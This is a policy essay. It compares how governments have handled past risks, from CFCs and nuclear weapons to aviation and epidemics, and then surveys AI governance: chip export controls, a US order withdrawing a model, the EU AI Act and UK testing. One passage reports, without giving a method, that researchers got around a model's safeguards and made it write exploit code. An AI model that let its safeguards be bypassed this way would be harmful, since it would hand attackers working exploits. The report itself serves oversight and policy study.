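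Other examples in Sandberg's chapter suggest that where a government applies pressure matters. In 2006, the United States restricted online gambling by forbidding banks and card companies to process the payments. People could get around the law, but it kept a large American market from developing. The government was less successful in the 1990s when it tried to control exports of strong encryption, because anyone could copy the algorithms and they spread abroad over the growing internet.

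Advanced AI has some features of both. Training the largest models takes expensive, specialised chips, which governments can try to control. A finished model is a file, and once its developer publishes it, it is as easy to copy as an encryption program. By Sandberg's conditions, restrictions on training are therefore more likely to work than restrictions on models that are already public. Low demand would not help either kind of restriction. Sandberg also concludes that "None of the bans have been watertight."

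### Valuable technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks people overestimate the strength of economic forces and how hard it is to resist a profitable technology. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that safety or ethical concerns had drastically slowed, though she guessed they had substantial economic value. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning, new recreational drugs and much medical research. She also listed nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, but wondered whether "these just aren't useful".

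If she is right, the saying attributed to Sandberg is wrong about some important cases. AI Impacts has looked systematically for such cases, which it calls "resisted technological temptations". In each, someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes the group's three detailed studies and gives rough estimates of what people gave up.

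Geoengineering might prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion in climate damage a year for $1 billion to $10 billion, but scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. Many countries have banned nuclear power or made it far more expensive, and the resulting losses can reach tens of billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives. In 2020, regulators and drug companies did not test vaccines by infecting volunteers with the coronavirus, though such trials might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner.

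These sums are large enough to suggest that financial incentives don't always determine the outcome. But AI Impacts raises a serious doubt about its own examples, because the people making the decisions might not have captured the gains. An electricity company that builds a nuclear plant instead of a coal plant saves lives, but nobody pays it for doing so. Pfizer would not necessarily have earned more by selling its vaccine two months earlier. AI companies are in a very different position because customers pay them directly for what their models can do.

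The restraint could also be fragile. Researchers treated geoengineering as almost taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke with that norm in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. One prestigious member can weaken a norm that depends on a small scientific community, even if it has held for decades. AI research now employs far more people, many of whom have built their careers on it.

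It is also doubtful whether governments showed good judgment in these cases. Grace's list includes an American ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria. The ban lasted from the 1970s into the 2000s, although strep A infections killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. AI Impacts' explanation is that regulators get blamed if they approve something harmful, but hardly anyone blames them for the benefits they prevent. This makes them able to resist great pressure, but also to resist it for too long. The examples are strong evidence that governments can restrain a valuable technology, but only weak evidence that they do so sensibly.

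Genetic engineering is probably the most hopeful case on Grace's list for restraint on AI. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers largely complied. In February 1975, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they agreed on precautions, which the National Institutes of Health turned into rules for the work it funded in 1976. The agency relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated. The scientists wanted the technology and disagreed about the danger, but they acted before anyone was hurt. However, their field was small and had almost no commercial investment. They also took the first step themselves, so governments mainly had to adopt a solution that the experts had already accepted.

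### How the candidates compare

The ratings below combine how closely each case resembles AI with how good the response was. They are judgments, and the entries marked "partly" are the easiest to dispute.

| Case | People wanted the technology | Rival powers had to cooperate | The danger was in dispute | Action came before disaster | Quality of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Good at limiting new nuclear states, poor at limiting arsenals |
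| Chemical weapons | Partly | Yes | No | No | Good, though slow and with serious breaches |
| Biological weapons | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Poor, because nobody could check compliance |
| Montreal Protocol | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very good |
| Y2K | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Good, with some waste |
| Asteroid tracking | No | No | Partly | Yes | Good, but behind schedule |

The Montreal Protocol is the strongest example. Governments overcame industry opposition, acted on incomplete science, and kept tightening the rules until they worked. Its only shortcoming as a model for AI is that CFCs were far less valuable than AI and companies could replace them. Anyone applying the model to AI would have to identify a substitute. Narrower systems that are easier to control might serve some purposes, but no one has a safe replacement for AGI as ICI did for CFCs.

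Nuclear non-proliferation comes second. It is the only one of the six cases in which states gave up, or never acquired, something many of them considered vital. Its great weakness as a model is that the strongest powers exempted themselves.

The choice for third place, between Y2K and the Chemical Weapons Convention, is closer. Y2K is the better choice if disputed warnings and early action matter most, since governments and companies spent heavily on a software problem that many people thought was exaggerated. Someone who cares more about verification would choose the Convention, which put inspectors inside rival powers' arsenals. Y2K seems slightly stronger, because an AI catastrophe on the scale Soares fears would leave no survivors to negotiate a treaty afterwards.

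None of the six fully meets all four criteria. This supports the pessimists' claim that AGI would be harder to handle than anything governments have handled before, at least if the aim is to stop companies and great powers from building it. The lack of a full match matters less for more modest aims, such as inspections or a common safety standard, which several of these agreements achieved.

The Montreal Protocol also comes closer to a clear reversal than the cases in which one government handled two risks in the same period. Banning CFCs cost more than stopping gain-of-function research would have, faced a stronger industry and needed more countries to agree, and the danger was no more obvious. The United States led that effort in 1987, yet it had no ban on funding dangerous virus research until 2026. But these events are almost forty years apart, so a pessimist could argue that the American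 government was simply more competent in 1987.

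## Why would the same government do well on one risk and badly on another?

Researchers have proposed five main reasons why a government might handle one risk well and another badly: how much people learn from accidents, who pays for protection, what voters reward, how the responsible agency hires and works, and how public attention changes after a disaster. Each has decent evidence behind it, but none explains every case.

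### Accidents as teachers

Air travel is the standard example of a risk that people have learned to manage. For decades, crashes were frequent enough to give investigators a steady supply of cases. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates American aviation accidents, publishes the causes and recommends changes. It can't force anyone to adopt them, but because it doesn't run the control towers or write the flying rules, it has little reason to excuse flaws in either. US airlines had no major fatal crashes between February 2009 and January 2025.

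On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, gave Congress the board's full analysis of the collision. The helicopter route passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying over the eastern shore at the route's maximum height would have been about 75 feet below a landing plane. After a near miss there in 2013, controllers proposed moving or closing that part of the route. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation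 and runs air traffic control, did neither, and the controllers recalled getting little explanation. They also asked the FAA to mark the danger spots on helicopter charts. The FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" only for movements on the ground.

The FAA also had plenty of data. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of a plane 348 times. From June 2022 to May 2025, an automated system flagged 874 possibly risky events in the area. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported close calls throughout. Homendy explains that the reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule.

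A near miss can teach people that a risky practice is safe, because nothing bad happened. Controllers at the airport routinely relied on pilots to see and avoid each other, and this worked every time until the crash. As flying gets safer, there are fewer crashes to learn from, so more of the lessons have to come from near misses, which someone has to look for. The helicopter route stayed in use for almost twelve years after the 2013 near miss, but the FAA removed the dangerous section 44 days after the crash.

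Some of this happened because the system had worsened. In 2023, the tower dropped a rule requiring supervisors to record when and why they gave one controller responsibility for both helicopters and planes. On the night of the crash, one controller was handling both, although enough staff were present to divide the work. The badly placed route was an older problem that had come to seem acceptable after years without a collision.

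### One epidemic in South Korea

A government can also learn a lot from one bad experience. In May 2015, a traveller brought MERS, a coronavirus, to South Korea from the Middle East. It spread through crowded hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. For more than two weeks the government refused to name the hospitals, so patients kept going to them.

South Korea's parliament then changed the law so officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency and use phone and bank card records to trace infected people's movements. The government hired more epidemic investigators and raised the rank of its disease control chief. Officials met test manufacturers in late January 2020, when the country had four known COVID-19 cases, and authorised the first commercial kit about a week later. The country reported roughly 900 COVID-19 deaths that year in a population of 52 million.

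The reforms can't fully explain South Korea's success. Japan had no MERS outbreak to learn from, yet it reported only about 3,500 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, with more than twice South Korea's population. Both countries did far better than the United States or most of Europe, so they probably shared other advantages, such as the public's readiness to wear masks.

South Korea's lessons from one kind of risk also did not carry over to others. After the ferry *Sewol* sank in April 2014, killing 304 people, most of them schoolchildren, the government reorganised its disaster agencies and promised a safer country. In October 2022, 159 people died in a crowd crush in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul. People in the street had been phoning the police for hours to warn of dangerous crowding. This is close to a case of a government failing at an easier risk than the one it handled well, since police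 manage crowds all the time and hardly anyone objects. However, the danger was less obvious beforehand than an approaching pandemic, and a new president had taken office in between.

### Who pays and who gains

Feedback doesn't help if the people with power would lose by acting on it. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that the politics of a rule depend on whether its costs and its benefits each fall on a small group or on nearly everyone.

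| | Nearly everyone gains a little | A small group gains a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Nearly everyone pays a little** | Majoritarian politics | Client politics |
| **A small group pays a lot** | Entrepreneurial politics | Interest-group politics |

Beneficiaries get their way most easily in client politics, because they lobby hard and nobody else notices the cost. In interest-group politics, two organised sides fight, often for many years. In majoritarian politics, nobody has much reason to lobby either way, so the outcome depends on whether enough people think the measure is a good idea.

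Most safety rules for industry belong to entrepreneurial politics. The companies that would pay for a rule know who they are, but the people whose lives it would save don't. Wilson thought such rules could still pass if a skilled advocate, whom he called an entrepreneur, roused the public. His best-known example was Ralph Nader, whose campaign helped produce the American car safety law of 1966. The discovery that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate Nader also helped the law pass.

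Wilson's scheme fits the Dutch record fairly well. Few people opposed flood protection, while cutting gas production threatened the treasury and two oil companies. The scheme may also help explain why Reagan National was so busy. In 2024, Congress allowed five more daily round trips there, over the objections of senators from Virginia and Maryland. The airlines and members of Congress who wanted direct flights home had a lot to gain, while any extra risk was spread thinly over millions of passengers. The extra flights may have had nothing to do with the collision, but Homendy describes controllers under pressure to handle more traffic.

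The ban on CFCs fits Wilson's types less well. It began as a clear case of entrepreneurial politics, and a forecaster in 1980 would have expected DuPont to keep opposing it. By 1986 the company had prospects of selling a substitute and changed sides. Wilson's types describe how people see their interests at one moment, which a new product or a threatened law can change.

### Votes for relief, none for levees

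Politicians also have to consider how a safety measure will affect their chances at the next election. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal disaster spending to presidential votes in US counties at the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and removed the effects of national swings. For the three years before each election, they counted both relief spending, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness spending, such as flood control.

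Voters rewarded disaster relief spending, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on their votes. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one additional vote for about every $27,000 spent. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

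Preparedness spending was nevertheless a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage over the next four years and about $15 in the long run. These estimates are quite uncertain. Sampling error alone puts the long-run figure anywhere from about $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. Governments probably fund the best projects first, so an additional dollar would prevent less damage than the average one.

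However, voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals. Relief that paid for shared needs, such as clearing debris, won the president's party no extra votes. Voters may therefore be responding to receiving money rather than preferring relief to preparedness. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals.

Later research supports the idea that voters reward politicians for relief. In elections from 1970 to 2006, voters favoured presidents who granted governors' requests for a disaster declaration and punished presidents who refused. In a research brief published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Jeffrey Clemens, Julia Payson and Stan Veuger found that federal pandemic aid was strongly related to how well incumbents did in elections from 2020 to 2022. To separate the effect of the money from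 that of the pandemic, they used the fact that states with more members of Congress per resident received more aid.

The claim that voters don't care about prevention has held up less well. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. When asked to choose, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the opposite. Participants also judged imaginary governors who had or hadn't raised spending, with a reminder that more spending meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Raising prevention spending helped a governor about 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending.

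People might give responsible answers to a survey and then vote differently. To check this, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures devoted to preventing natural disasters. Voters approved 82% of the 11 that legislatures had put on general-election ballots, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots. With only 11 measures, one more defeat would have erased the difference, but the results give little sign that voters oppose prevention.

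In *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (2021), Bechtel and Mannino found that Americans also respond sensibly to price. They described a dam that would prevent about $20 million of flood damage, and randomly set its cost at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Support fell as the cost rose. Information about how well prevention works also changed people's views, to a similar degree among supporters of different parties.

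The surveys and the election results can both be right, because participants in the experiment knew what each governor had done, whereas few real voters know whether anyone strengthened the local levee. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief than prevention. If so, politicians neglect prevention partly because they misjudge the voters, and publicity might help. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency, FEMA, gave 57 communities grants of up to $1 million to prepare for disasters, with much local involvement. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to them in those communities than elsewhere. That is only a hint, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

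Two cases don't fit the pattern. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government spent heavily on preventing another attack, probably because voters can see airport security. After Hurricane Katrina, the government sent the Gulf Coast more than $94.8 billion in relief, but President Bush's party did badly in the next two national elections. Healy and Malhotra suspect that pictures of the slow rescue mattered more than the money that followed, though the Iraq war and the financial crisis must have mattered too.

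### Experts who can hire other experts

Two agencies under the same president can differ in ways that voters and lobbies don't explain. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter compared three American departments between 1862 and 1928. Officials in the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture built reputations for expertise and found allies in many political camps, so politicians hesitated to overrule them. One result was the food and drug law of 1906, which the Department of Agriculture's chemists had campaigned for. The Interior Department never built that kind of reputation and support.

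In *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020), the sociologist Erin Metz McDonnell looked for similar agencies in much weaker states, mainly Ghana. She argued that they depended on small groups of capable officials who could choose their own colleagues and keep political interference out. If she is right, a government doesn't need to reform its whole civil service before one office can work well.

Books about successful agencies can make independence look better than it is, because agencies that used their independence badly get less attention. The 2018 survey of Brazil's federal officials avoids some of this problem by including weak agencies as well as strong ones. Katherine Bersch and Francis Fukuyama combined it with staff records from 95 agencies. They considered independence from politicians separately from discretion, meaning freedom from detailed rules. *Two Faces of Autonomy*, a summary from the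 Stanford research centre CDDRL, reports that officials who saw their agency as more independent also rated its work more highly. Agencies did worse with either too much discretion or too little.

The effects also depended on an agency's capacity, which Bersch and Fukuyama measured by its resources, salaries, career lengths and share of expert staff. An agency without expertise may gain little from independence, and political control might even improve it if politicians appoint good people. The study's main weakness is that the same officials rated both their agency's independence and its quality, so someone who likes their job may have rated both highly.

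Rich (2022), in *Outsourcing Bureaucracy to Evade Accountability*, found that rules meant to prevent corruption made it harder for Brazilian agencies to recruit experts and spend their budgets. Directors of two of the country's most admired social programmes got around the rules by moving much of the work to organisations outside the state. Anyone judging those programmes by their official staff lists would therefore have badly underestimated them. Rich warns that the outsourcing may weaken the government in the long run, even though it helped the programmes at first.

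The FAA doesn't fit this explanation well. It had experts, data and a fine reputation, and so did the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before it shipped faulty COVID-19 tests. At Reagan National, the controllers who best understood the danger had no authority over the helicopter charts, and the officials with that authority turned them down. Experts can protect people only if they can influence the decision. A strong reputation may make that harder, because it gives outsiders less reason to check the agency's work.

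### When a disaster changes policy

A disaster can briefly overcome all these obstacles. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls such disasters focusing events. They are sudden and harmful, they hit a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of them at the same time. Most of the warning shots discussed in the AI debate would be focusing events.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States and found that a disaster's effect depended heavily on who was ready to use it. Engineers and seismologists used earthquakes to press for research and better building standards. No comparable group pressed for action after hurricanes, so Congress talked mainly about relief. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a deadlock of more than a decade and led to a new law the next year, partly because the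 main proposals already existed. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant also drew great attention, but both sides of the nuclear debate were already well organised, and each interpreted the accident in its own way.

A distant disaster can help a proposal that is already waiting, as it did with California's levees. In January 2005, experts called the Central Valley's flood risk a "ticking time bomb". Little happened until Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The next year, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, with majorities in favor even in places that would get little of the protection.

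Public attention to a risk fades after a disaster. Late in 2006, according to surveys that Healy and Malhotra cite, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called flood protection the top concern. The surveys asked different questions, which exaggerates the fall, but it was surely large. Hurricane Betsy had led to a federal project in 1965 to strengthen the city's defences. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the project was unfinished when Katrina hit in 2005.

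Most disasters don't attract even this much attention. In Healy and Malhotra's data, counties with more disaster damage received more relief but no significant increase in preparedness spending. Personal experience doesn't seem to change people's minds much either. Bechtel and Mannino found that Americans who had lived through a disaster were no more supportive of preparedness than those who hadn't, whether they reported the experience or researchers inferred it from where they lived. Patience predicted support better than experience did.

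Birkland's account does not easily explain what happened to pandemic preparedness after COVID-19. The event was enormous and experts had a plan, yet the proposed $30 billion was dropped. A worked-out proposal seems to help, but it also needs supporters who will fight for it when Congress looks for cuts.

### Nine British hazards

*The Government of Risk*, by Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin, is the most direct attempt to compare explanations of this kind. It covers nine British hazards, and three dangers appear twice in different settings: radon in homes and in workplaces, benzene in the open air and in workplaces, and pesticides in food and in drinking water. These pairs are useful because when Britain treats the same substance differently in two places, the substance's chemistry can't be the whole reason.

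They tested three explanations. If governments correct market failures, they should step in where people can't find out about a danger or avoid it at reasonable cost. If governments follow public opinion, the strictest rules should cover whatever people fear most. If organised interests decide, the rules should favour the groups with the most at stake and the best lobbyists.

In an earlier comparison of four regimes, Hood and colleagues had already found that market failure was a poor explanation. Public opinion did little better, at least when they measured it by media attention, which had no clear link to how Britain regulated the hazards. Organised interests therefore look like the best of the three explanations, but mainly because the other two did poorly. They also found that no single explanation was enough for a whole regime, because different parts of the same regime can have different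 causes. For example, a lobby might shape the legal standard, while enforcement depends on local inspectors' habits.

The study also casts doubt on explanations that apply to a whole society. The sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that modern societies are increasingly preoccupied with the dangers they produce. Regulatory Frontlines notes that this can't fully explain how countries regulate risks, since the British regimes differed so much from one another. Widespread concern about danger might increase regulation everywhere, but it can't explain why a government regulates benzene differently from radon.

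Pressure on an agency doesn't always make it better at its job. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) examined demands for openness in six of the British regimes and found strong demands in only three. Officials in those three often responded in ways that also protected them from blame. For instance, after a 1997 law required the police to register child sex offenders, the police, probation officers and social services began to share information and use written checklists. This probably improved their decisions, but it also meant that the agencies would share the blame if an offender reoffended, and that each official could show they had followed the procedure. Some local councils refused to house ex-offenders, which moved the risk elsewhere.

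### What a forecaster can see beforehand

Someone who wants to predict how a government will handle a new hazard can use only what is visible before the outcome.

| Cause | Visible beforehand | Usually clear only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from accidents | How often harm occurs, who investigates it, and whether anyone studies near misses | Whether managers act on what the investigators find |
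| Costs and benefits | Who would pay, who would gain, and how well organised they are | Whether opponents find a substitute and change sides |
| Voters' rewards | Whether people would notice the protection or receive money | Which failures will dominate the news |
| The agency | Hiring rules, pay, expert staff and political appointments | Whether expert advice reaches the people who decide |
| Attention after disasters | Whether a worked-out proposal exists, and who would fight for it | When a disaster will happen and how people will interpret it |

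Some of these causes affect a whole government. The same voters judge a president on floods and on epidemics, and the same hiring laws often cover many agencies. Shared causes like these move performance in different domains up or down together, which raises ρ, the correlation between domains. The frequency of accidents and the strength of the opposing lobby vary much more between hazards, which lowers ρ. So a failure is most informative about other domains that share its causes. If a government neglected a rare hazard because nobody had practice with it and a strong industry opposed the rules, its handling of another rare hazard with a strong industry behind it is a greater concern than its handling of the next flood.

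The five causes explain past results much better than they predict new ones. There are so many that anyone can find one to fit a known result. If an agency with many experts succeeds, people can credit its expertise, and if it fails, they can blame lobbyists or voters. Nobody has worked out how much weight each cause deserves. A fair test would be to rate a hazard on all five and publish a forecast before the outcome is known.

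Aviation shows that such a forecast needs data about the specific risk. In 2024, anyone who knew about the 348 close encounters over Washington and the rejected proposals would have been alarmed, despite the FAA's good reputation. But few people could have known, since the airline whose jet crashed had no access to the best data and the Army didn't ask for any. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA publish a database of close encounters, so that outsiders can see where the next collision is most likely.

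## How have governments handled AI so far?

Governments have several separate tasks related to AI, and their agencies have performed some much better than others. The United States has the longest record and the most influence, because most of the leading AI developers are American.

### Keeping chips from China

On 7 October 2022, the day after Soares published *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. ChatGPT came out almost two months later. Officials had noticed that AI could affect the military balance, and they acted before any disaster, at substantial cost to Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips.

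The choices since then have been less consistent. In May 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was dropping a Biden-era worldwide licensing scheme. A year later, it was not enforcing the scheme but had not formally repealed it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than those the 2022 rules had blocked. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That may be right, but their argument is hard to reconcile with the reasons for the original ban.

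Enforcement has been the weakest part. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, but trade statistics from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons.

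BIS had grown before this. GAO reports that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But much of the recent money went to enforcing sanctions on Russia and to a new office for securing information technology. The bureau's head, Kessler (2026), told a House committee in July that enforcement was "spread too thin" and asked for an increase from $122 million to $301 million. The $122 million is about 4% of the value of the chips that may have passed through Malaysia.

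The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how hard it is to enforce export restrictions on AI chips. In October 2023, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Three weeks later, Megaspeed's ownership moved to a new Singapore entity. Megaspeed had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, but it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without needing a licence. McGuire gives this account in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing partly on reporting by the *New York Times*. Nvidia reportedly stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but other companies continued to supply it.

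On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said that Nvidia had complied with the rules and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. After four years of controls, senators still could not find out how many chips had been smuggled.

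Even so, the controls have probably had a large effect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen over time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts smuggled chips and computing rented from abroad, and puts China's share at about an eighth. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies might have had less money for chips than American companies anyway, so the controls may not account for the whole difference.

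### A model withdrawn and restored

The federal government had been testing new AI models for almost two years before it forced one off the market. Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave testers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not require the results to be made public and left out some leading developers.

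In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House drafted an order on AI security. The draft would have asked developers for up to 90 days' access before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Trump pulled the draft on 21 May, reportedly because of worries that it would slow American companies competing with China.

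The version Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, asked for 30 days and made participation voluntary. It told agencies to design a classified test to decide which models it covers, and to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. It provided no new money. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) considered the order a good framework for regulation but wanted it made mandatory.

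On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

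The concern turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But if it is even roughly right, the government withdrew a product with hundreds of millions of users over something people could already do with other products.

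Officials had a better argument than the Amazon report. One told Axios that the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The official also said the administration had earlier asked Anthropic to delay the release. Buying time for defence could be a reasonable goal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the same remarks but still condemns the order because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

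The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. It also promised federal testers earlier access to its models. Bove (2026) concluded in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the market was otherwise back where it had been before the order.

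The order also affected other developers. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the voluntary scheme had become compulsory in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion.

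The Center for American Progress concedes that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to unchecked power, because a president could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's without explaining either decision. The worry has some basis, since earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the June order was about safety or part of that dispute.

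The administration finished its framework for reviewing models by August but has not published it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the text (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). At the end of October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*). It did so despite an agreement with the group in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

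Some secrecy is sensible, since a published test of hacking ability could help hackers. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that officials could keep the test classified and still publish a rough threshold, so developers would know whether the review applies to them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that outsiders also didn't know who has access to the framework or whether it stops companies from sharing models with allied governments.

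### Replacing weak encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and kept the details secret. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch to newer cryptography faster. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed the discovery, according to *The Record*.

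This looks like the most sensible American response to an AI danger so far. Officials acted on the companies' warning before anyone was known to have exploited the weaknesses, and they gave network owners specific instructions. The two companies said the weaknesses do not affect the newest federal standards, which the government published in 2024 after an eight-year effort to prepare for quantum computers. That effort had already produced most of the solution to this AI danger.

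Conditions were also unusually favourable, because only spies and criminals benefit from weak encryption. The hard part, replacing cryptography in old equipment, is still to come and takes years. The federal government's target for finishing had been 2035.

The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography. In their statement, the companies announced tighter access to the findings but no pause. A pause might slow criminals who would copy the work, but it could leave defenders unaware of weaknesses that another country finds.

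### Laws in Brussels, testers in London

The European Union wrote a general law, the AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024. It bans a few uses, sets duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and regulates "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. Lawmakers began work on the act in 2021 and added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, so they noticed the risk early and could change their plans.

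Carrying out the law has been harder. The main high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them were late. On 27 July, six days before the deadline, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the *National Law Review* reported that month. Postponing rules that companies did not yet know how to follow was reasonable, and the duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risks, stayed in place. But companies now have reason to hope that the new dates will be postponed too.

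Britain set up an AI agency before it wrote an AI law. In April 2023, the government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce. When the taskforce's chair arrived that June, the department in charge employed only one full-time specialist in advanced AI. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute and had recruited senior researchers from leading AI companies. By the end of 2024 it was testing major models before their release. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Anthropic lists it among the testers who tried to defeat Fable's safeguards before launch. LawAI reports that Germany has since set up an institute with the same name.

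The institute is a good example of a capable unit inside an ordinary civil service. It could offer higher salaries than usual and let technical people choose their colleagues, much as the more successful agencies in Ghana and Brazil did. Its task was easier than most in this field because it cost little and threatened nobody's profits. The institute has needed companies' permission to test their models and can't stop a release. The British government that took office in 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models but delayed the bill.

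### China's rules and the talks with Washington

China was the first large country with binding rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Regulators published a draft in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final rules took effect that August. Companies must register public services that could influence public opinion, and those services must pass a security assessment. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label content made by AI.

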